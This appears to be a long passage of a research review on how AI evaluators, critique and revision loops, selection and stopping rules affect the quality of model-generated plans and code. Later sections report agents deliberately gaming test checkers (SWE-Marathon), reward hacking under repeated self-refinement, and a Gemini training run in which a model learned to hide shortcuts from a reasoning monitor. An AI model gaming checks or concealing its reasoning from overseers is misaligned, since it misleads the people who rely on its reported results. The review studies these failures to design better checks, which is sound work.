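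There is better evidence that a different model helps. *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how readily evaluators accepted their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every evaluator was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each evaluator was and how readily evaluators accepted each model's errors.

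Capability also matters, and it can outweigh the benefit of using a different model as the evaluator. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 looked for errors in solutions to hard mathematics problems. All three found errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, and it was the weakest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, even though it came from a different company. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini's errors, so replacing Gemini with GPT-5 as the evaluator would not have made those errors easy to find.

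### Two coding models review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems. One model wrote a program. The reviewing model then read the problem and the program and returned a final version, so it acted as both evaluator and reviser. The reviewer could not run the code. Hidden tests checked whether the program was correct before and after the review.

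| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own programs, more than two-thirds of the 18.1 points it gained from Claude's review. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a different model. The experiment did not include a second draft written from scratch, so some of the improvement may not have required a critique either. At least one repair only removed formatting marks that had prevented the grader from reading the program.

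An evaluator built on a different model can break more working programs without repairing more faulty ones. On Claude's programs, GPT-5.5 and Claude each repaired 3 of the 10 wrong ones, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the 106 right ones and Claude broke only 3. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to change anything, since their prompt always asked for a final program. They also point out that the design cannot separate the effect of which model reviewed which from the difference in ability. Claude was much better at these problems, so using a different model as the reviewer also changed the reviewer's strength. For a team with access to both models, the cheapest good choice was to have Claude write the program without a review, which gave 91.4% at about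 $0.23 per problem, compared with 89.7% at $0.44 when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs.

Since May 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered Rubber Duck with Claude models reviewing the work of GPT models, as well as the reverse. The results of Xiang and colleagues are a good reason to test each direction separately, and to retest when the models change. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

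Newer models are not necessarily reliable reviewers. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) had recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished changes to real software projects without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. An outside check was more useful. Ten coding agents each worked through chains of 20 successive requests. On average, they completed 51% of the chains without feedback and 59% when they were told that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it.

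### Detection, uptake and repair

A critique improves a wrong plan only if the evaluator rejects the plan (detection), the reviser changes it in response (uptake), and the changed plan is right (repair). Precision, the share of rejections that are justified, also matters.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted all of these in a September 2026 pilot with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three evaluators then each judged all 100 solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

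| Result | Gemini itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| Rejected answers that Gemini changed | 35 of 59 | 24 of 28 | 0 of 2 |
| Answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Answers damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Gemini rejected 14 more of its own wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but repaired three fewer. Of the answers Gemini rejected, 69% were wrong, compared with 96% for gpt-oss-20b. It rejected 18 right answers, which did little harm only because it ignored 15 of those rejections when it revised. The other three answers became wrong. In one case, Gemini misapplied a fact about circles in its critique and changed a correct answer of 17 to 7. If it had changed all 18 right answers to wrong ones, its final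 accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no review. A poor evaluator can therefore have a low damage rate if the reviser ignores its mistakes, but it would do more damage with a reviser that followed its critiques more often.

Gemini also acted on gpt-oss-20b's rejections more often than on its own, leaving 14% of the rejected answers unchanged compared with 41%. The largest loss, however, came from revised answers that were still wrong. When Gemini changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right in 9 of 32 cases after self-critique and in 12 of 24 after critiques from gpt-oss-20b. Better critiques could explain this difference, but gpt-oss-20b may also have rejected answers that were easier to fix.

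Precision and uptake mattered more than detection in this pilot, but it was small. The 12-point gain over no review is statistically clear, while the six-point difference between the two evaluators is not. Tanveer also gives no solo score for gpt-oss-20b, so its advantage could come from being a different model, being better at mathematics, or both. A rate limit cut off 16% of its reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so its true detection rate may be higher. The result for the Llama evaluator is clearer, since it doubled token use without changing any answers.

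The pilot builds on *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, May 2026), which examined self-correction and debates among three agents, using five models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong. How often the models changed an answer varied much more, from 1.3% to 21% in debates.

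Revision raises accuracy whenever it corrects more answers than it spoils. This can happen even when most revisions are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. Nilayam and colleagues are therefore mistaken to infer that adding agents or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy while most revisions are wrong. In their debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's revisions were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, which they attribute partly to majority voting. They also count any changed answer as a detection, so their figures do not separate errors that a model missed from errors that it noticed but left in place. Tanveer separates them by counting rejections and changes individually.

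An evaluator's advice can often go unused even when it is right. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two systems on 4,181 olympiad problems, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a reviewer sent advice to a separate solver. In the second, three agents discussed one shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved.

| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
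|---|---|---|
| Precision of criticism | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers left alone after false criticism | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more precise, but the solver did not act on most of its useful advice. This resistance to advice also protected right answers from bad critiques, so making the solver follow more advice would help only if the critiques are mostly right. The shared discussion also used about 54% more tokens, and the two systems differed in other ways, including which agents could see the current answer and which had to approve it.

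Yang and colleagues then tried to increase uptake in the first system. When they required the solver to acknowledge each critique, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could comply by writing an acknowledgement and keeping its answer. Placing the advice directly in the solver's working text also lowered uptake, to 22.7%, but raised the share solved to 86.3%, slightly above the original system, so uptake cannot be the whole explanation. Still, every role used the same model in these tests, so the way a system delivers a critique can matter as much as which model writes it.

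### A mixed pair of evaluators

Two evaluators can also review the same plan independently and pool what they find. In October 2026, Song tested this on the 150 planted errors in 900 review sessions. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 64 of the errors between them (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

The two models found partly different errors. Claude found 21 that GPT-5.4 missed, GPT-5.4 found 29 that Claude missed, and both found another 35. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if they had missed errors independently, so they tended to miss the same ones.

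But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two. Of the 145 errors with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored lower than Claude did in a fresh session. The study therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

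The best choice may also depend on the material. GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 score than Claude on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%), but a slightly lower one on programs (37.2% against 40.7%). Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

The data have serious problems, which Song describes openly:

- Song excluded one same-session run because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining Claude records have no raw output to check them against.
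- Fourteen sessions with other models failed, and Song excluded those too.
- An automatic program matched complaints to planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could credit a complaint that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem.
- The program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit.

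Claude's three runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used the first. Across all the combinations Song reports, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews therefore does not depend on using the first run, but the matching problem could affect all of these figures.

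### Do more evaluators help?

A third or fourth evaluator adds little if it repeats what the others found. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in reviews of 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the human reviews came from the journals. Among pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point about the same part of a paper, compared with about 3% of the human pairs.

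That sevenfold difference exaggerates the gap. Longer reviews produce more possible pairs, most of which cannot match. Two identical lists of four separate criticisms would score 25%, while two identical lists of nine would score 11%. The AI reviews, which the researchers capped at five criticisms, had about four each, and the human reviews had about nine. The AI reviewers also worked from the same prompt. Even allowing for list length, they repeated one another considerably more than the humans did.

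The AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms, which limited how much a panel of them could add. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised about 61%. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel was still useful, because it raised about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as another human did. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and experts judged 82% of those correct.

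Adding agents can duplicate checking, but it can also reduce it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. All members of a team used the same model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

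With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two less capable models. In the teams, each programmer built one part and often never tested the whole program on patient data. Agents that found missed cases were less likely to fix the fault if it was outside their own part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in groups fail to act in emergencies.

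To test this explanation, the researchers recorded three behaviours in each run, namely whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm or tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than teams. After they adjusted for those behaviours, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that missing checks explain much of the gap on this task. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

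Srinivasan and colleagues tried extra review by dedicated reviewers for each programmer, by other programmers and by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to check the safety of the whole system. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. None of these changes consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. This agent could edit any file and had to make sure the complete program met the safety goal. Results were most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. On the sepsis task, that combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The specification alone raised it by about 15 points but did not increase testing, so it seems to have made the programmers' individual decisions more cautious.

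The experiments used only Claude models. They also forced a choice between safety and cost, so a lower safety score partly reflected a different compromise, not just undetected errors. The result still suggests that when a planner has several evaluators, one should be responsible for testing the complete plan. If each evaluator checks only its own part, two parts can pass their checks and still conflict, as with the two trucks whose routes crossed.

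## Can revision raise the score without improving the plan?

Revision can raise the score without improving the plan, because a revision loop keeps any change that raises the score, even if the score rose only because the evaluator made a mistake. For instance, the evaluator might rate a plan as safer because it includes a long list of precautions. Such changes can accumulate over many rounds, so an evaluator that is rarely wrong about a planner's first drafts can be much less accurate on plans that have been revised many times.

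### How selection favours the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the real quality of a planner's plans is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The evaluator scores 98% of the plans exactly right. The other 2% contain something that makes it score them 10, although their real quality is 2. A team draws several plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen plan | Average real quality | Share of the score due to error |
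|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 9% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 17% |
| 50 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 70% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. But a set of 100 candidates has an 87% chance of including at least one misleading plan, and whenever the set includes one, a misleading plan gets the highest score.

Ordinary random noise does less harm. Suppose real quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds normally distributed noise of the same size. The best of 10 plans then scores about 7.2 and is worth 6.1, while the best of 100 scores about 8.5 and is worth 6.8. The score exaggerates more as the number of candidates grows, but the plan still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and noise, which is simplest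 when the noise averages zero:

expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When plan quality and evaluator noise have equal variances, on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is noise. Under this rule, a higher score always means a better plan on average. If average quality falls as the score rises, the evaluator must be making errors of another kind, such as the rare but large ones in the table.

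### From trained evaluators to revised essays

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI measured such a fall. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead, a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small evaluators, either by choosing the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the score from the large reward model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small evaluator kept rising.

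For the best of *n* answers, the true score followed a simple curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes, α is the initial benefit, and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at about 150 candidates and fall by a third by 60,000. The researchers chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also fitted a later experiment with up to 60,000.

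Larger evaluators and more training data improved the true scores. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its evaluator score and its true score was about the same. The "true" score itself came from another model, so the study measured how one model's scores diverge from another's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

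A revision loop can produce the same divergence without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge for five rounds on 23 personal essays from college applications. The judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay. Three people graded each draft with the same rubric, and nobody saw two drafts of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round.

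The judge had the earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt. When Pan and colleagues gave each essay to the same model without that history, its scores stayed close to the human scores. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays about as people did, and it inflated its scores only when it had taken part in the revisions.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could read. The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when both read one round and larger when both read three. When one read three and the other read one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues think a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But with only 23 essays in each setting, a real gap could have gone undetected, so the result for the judge without a history is better evidence. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its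 human scores rose in the later rounds. For GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the judge's and the human scores kept rising, perhaps because it leaves the least room for interpretation.

### Why more attempts can't overcome a weak test

Pass/fail tests limit what extra attempts can achieve, even though they give no score to climb. Suppose a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that extra attempts can't make a passing program more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a single task. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of ending with a right program after up to *N* attempts is

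(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

If a model is right 30% of the time, and the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones, then *a* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.37. Five attempts give a 73% chance of a right program, and more attempts can't raise that above 81%. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the limit is 53%, so a stronger model that is right 60% of the time would do better with a single attempt.

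Later acceptances are also less reliable, as in a revision loop, because the easy tasks pass early. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short programming exercises, using the original tests to accept programs and a much larger set to check them. They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama and Code Llama models. If the penalty is high enough, it is better not to use the model at all.

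The tests in that study never rejected a correct program, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. With more attempts, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

The programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with a model's ability. Both findings can be true. If a model is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. For the model in the earlier example, the figure is 19%, although only a tenth of its wrong programs pass.

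### Choosing how hard to select

If quality rises and then falls as candidates are added, the best number of candidates is where quality peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to an auction, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for a family of selection methods that includes taking the best of *n*, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. In the example with misleading plans, quality peaks at seven candidates.

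A single peak is easy to search for, and HedgeTune calculates the best setting from a sample of outputs that have both evaluator scores and true scores. It can also tune a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring candidate but sometimes picks a lower one. In one test, the evaluator was wrong about only the top-scoring 5% of answers. With around 50 or more candidates, the tuned rule still did about 10% better than always taking the top score.

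Khalaf and colleagues call this kind of decline inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. The theorem covers selection from independent candidates. In a revision loop, each plan depends on the last critique, so quality could rise and fall more than once. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, accuracy kept improving with more candidates when a pessimistic correction was applied to the scores, whereas it rose and then fell under ordinary selection.

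### Current coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could repeatedly run a visible set of tests, each of which checked one feature. A hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would, and added no new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

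Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones under all three ways of organising the search. The gap grew with the size of the project. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Still, size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

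More rounds of revision did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents kept adding fixes for individual features without repairing the structure those features share.

They call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A few programs did memorise the visible tests, but a conscientious programmer who fixed one failing test at a time could also end up with features that don't work together. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much test results can overstate quality than of how often agents cheat.

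*SWE-Marathon* (2026) instead counted deliberate attempts to game the checker. Agents tried this in at least one run on 15 of 20 very long programming tasks, and produced an actual exploit in at least one run on 10. None of the exploits earned a reward. According to the study, one likely cause of the attempts is that they used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Long tasks also give an agent hours to examine the tests.

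### When the scores also train the planner

Training a planner on an evaluator's scores carries the evaluator's mistakes into later tasks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this process in small Qwen models. Each model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' written reasoning. Over two cycles, the share of its own answers that the four-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

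Two controls identify the cause. An untrained copy of the judge accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by about three points.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit. With *Q* as the share of right answers, *f* as the false acceptance rate and *r* as the false rejection rate,

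gap = (1 − *Q*)*f* − *Qr* ≤ 1 − *Q*

A small gap does not mean that the judge catches errors, because the gap can't exceed the planner's error rate. That limit is 80 points for a planner that is right 20% of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84% of the time. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 8.6 points, yet after training the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

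Training can also teach a planner to hide what an evaluator objects to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was not visible during training, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

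The 61% refers to wording, and it probably exaggerates how much open discussion of shortcuts declined. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 at the start would have become 126. The shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. An evaluator that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

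This was one small run, and most training combines many pressures at once. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much each pressure contributes to making a trait more common.

### Which checks help

Held-out tests are the most direct way to detect an inflated score, and both SpecBench and Zhou's study relied on them, but they don't prevent the inflation. A team also has to keep them out of the revision loop, because picking the version with the best hidden score makes the hidden tests another target. Writing them also takes work. SpecBench had an average of 93 hidden tests per project, compared with 59 visible ones.

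Changing the evaluator helps in some cases. In the essay experiment, a fresh copy of the same model removed most of the inflation. In Zhou's experiment, evaluators from other companies accepted more of the wrong answers after training, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that required all three to approve still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs, and 65% on average. The results probably differ because GPT-3.5's judgement was distorted by the history in its prompt, which a new evaluator doesn't receive, whereas Zhou's training put the persuasive error into the answer itself.

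Taking a majority vote can even increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a single verdict accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a majority of several verdicts accepts 95% and 60%. The vote accepts about 6% more right answers but 20% more wrong ones, so a larger share of what it accepts is wrong. Iyengar found this effect with language-model judges on one mathematics benchmark but not on a set of difficult science questions.

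Changing the order of the judge's work did help in Zhou's experiment. When the same judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the given one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The false acceptance rate also stayed at zero when Zhou used this method as the training reward. However, the judge must be able to solve the problem, an objection that *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) raises in its title. The method is also harder to apply to plans, because two correct plans for the same tower can list different steps, and an evaluator that required an exact match would reject many valid plans.

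Human spot checks can reveal errors that every model misses, but a small sample cannot rule out that the evaluator occasionally accepts bad plans. It can also mislead a team that uses the same sample for tuning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software repositories used to adjust its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. People should therefore check plans that weren't used to adjust the evaluator, including some that have already been through the revision loop.

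A small set of labels can still be enough to choose between settings. Iyengar used small labelled pilots to decide how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much checking to do. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible ones, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The pilot only has to rank the settings correctly, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the choice. However, the pilot labels came from public benchmarks, and a team with open-ended plans would have to pay people to produce labels.

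## When should the loop stop, and which plan should it keep?

A revision loop needs one rule for when to stop and another for which plan to return. According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), most loops run for a fixed number of rounds and return their last output. Such a loop may finish an easy task in one round and keep revising, or run out of rounds before finishing a hard one. Its last plan may also be worse than an earlier one.

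### What the common rules assume

| Rule | When the loop stops | Plan it returns | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | After a set number of revisions | The latest | Revision repairs more plans than it damages in every round |
| First acceptance | At the first approval | The approved plan | The evaluator rarely approves wrong plans, including heavily revised ones |
| Majority of votes | When most of several verdicts are approvals | The approved plan | The evaluator's mistakes vary from one reading to the next |
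| Score threshold | When the score reaches a set level | The plan that reached it | A given score means the same thing for every task and planner |
| Best so far | After a set number of revisions | The highest-scoring version | The evaluator ranks versions correctly, even those written to please it |

The best fixed number of rounds depends on the task. In *SEPAL* (2026), a system in which models revise their answers after reading a critic's comments, the first round raised average accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%. Three more rounds added only 0.4 points, because newly broken answers offset most of the newly fixed ones. On one set of yes/no reading questions, the gain kept growing, from 5.7 points after one round to 6.9 after four, but on a set of harder reasoning tasks it shrank from 4.0 to 3.3.

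Wu and colleagues compared several rules in their stress test, in which the altered problems led the reviser to spoil most right answers.

| Rule | Valid answers returned |
|---|---|
| No revision | 70.0% |
| One revision of every answer | 24.6% |
| Five revisions of every answer | 11.6% |
| Stop when more than four of eight votes approve | 69.0% |
| Stop when at least seven of eight votes approve | 56.2% |
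| Return the last version that won a majority | 50.4% |
| Return the version with the most votes | 69.6% |

The stricter vote threshold did worse than the simple majority. Each vote wrongly rejected a valid answer about 18% of the time. If votes were independent, a valid answer would win a majority 96% of the time but get seven or more votes only 57% of the time. The stricter threshold therefore sent many more valid answers to a reviser that usually made them invalid.

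A threshold can also be too strict when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied a coding agent and an evaluator that scored its patches from 0 to 1. With one attempt per task, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. This comparison counts a discarded patch as a failure, so a team that would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still prefer the threshold.

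Other rules stop the loop when the plan or its score stops changing much. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* proposes stopping when the answer no longer changes and its quality score no longer improves. *CyberCorrect* (2026) stops when the evaluator's error score barely changes. If an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, CyberCorrect treats the loop as alternating between answers and returns the version with the lowest error score. It also undoes any revision that noticeably worsens the score. These rules save computation, but a plan can stop changing because the reviser fails to find further improvements, so stability is weak evidence that the plan is right.

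### Stopping when another revision would do more harm than good

VRR-Stop, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, compares the likely benefit of one more revision with the likely damage. It needs five estimates: the share of first plans that are valid, the evaluator's false acceptance rate *f* and false rejection rate *r*, and the reviser's repair rate α and damage rate β.

The loop starts with a prior probability *p* that the plan is valid. The evaluator then votes several times. After *k* approvals and *n* rejections, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability *b*:

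*b* = *p*(1 − *r*)ᵏ*r*ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *r*)ᵏ*r*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)*f*ᵏ(1 − *f*)ⁿ]

Suppose *p* is 0.5, *f* is 0.2, *r* is 0.1 and the evaluator votes four times. The middle columns give the chance of one particular order of votes.

| Approvals out of four | If the plan is valid | If the plan is wrong | Probability that it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 | 92% |
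| 2 | 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 | 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.0256 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 | 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 | 1% |

One more revision changes the probability of a valid plan by (1 − *b*)α − *b*β, where the first term is the chance of repairing an invalid plan and the second is the chance of damaging a valid one. The change is positive only while *b* is below α/(α + β). Compulsory revision moves every planner towards that same level.

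With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the boundary is 0.6. After three approvals the probability is 92%, and a revision would lower it by about 16 points, so the loop stops. After two approvals the probability is 24%, and a revision would raise it to 42%, so the loop revises. That 42% becomes the prior for the next round, where three approvals would raise the probability to 89% and the loop would stop.

Unlike a majority rule, VRR-Stop can make different decisions from the same votes. In Wu and colleagues' ordinary setting, the reviser rarely did damage and the boundary for stopping was about 95%, so a plan with a 92% probability of being correct would be revised again. If the planner were initially right 90% of the time, two approvals out of four would leave a 74% probability that the plan was correct, and the loop would stop if the boundary were 60%.

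The rule looks only one revision ahead and assumes that the new plan replaces the old one. A loop that kept both plans could risk more revisions if its evaluator could identify the better one. VRR-Stop also returns its latest plan when it runs out of rounds, however low the probability has fallen.

### How much VRR-Stop gained

In the stress test, VRR-Stop returned valid answers to 72.2% of 500 problems after an average of 0.72 revisions. Wu and colleagues emphasise that this is 60.6 points better than five compulsory revisions. Most of that benefit came from avoiding harmful revisions, since 70.0% of the first answers were already valid and never revising would have gained 58.4 of those points. The remaining 2.2 points have a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so they are compatible with no gain.

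The same rule did slightly worse, at 69.4%, when the researchers gave it the true error rates instead of estimates. The estimated false acceptance rate was too low, which gives each approval more weight and stops the loop sooner. That error probably helped because revision was usually harmful in this test.

VRR-Stop can also miss a change in the reviser partway through the loop. In another experiment, a length limit cut off many first answers, and two rounds of revision raised validity from 45% to 87% by completing them. The researchers then altered the reviser's copy of the problem from the third round on, and validity fell to 12% by the sixth. Only 69.3% of the answers VRR-Stop returned were valid, well below the 87% after two rounds. It missed the change because it used repair and damage rates from the first round.

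### When the evaluator barely beats chance

The worst result came from the Llama 3 evaluator, which approved valid and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. With VRR-Stop, 22.3% of the answers were valid, compared with 80.3% without revision.

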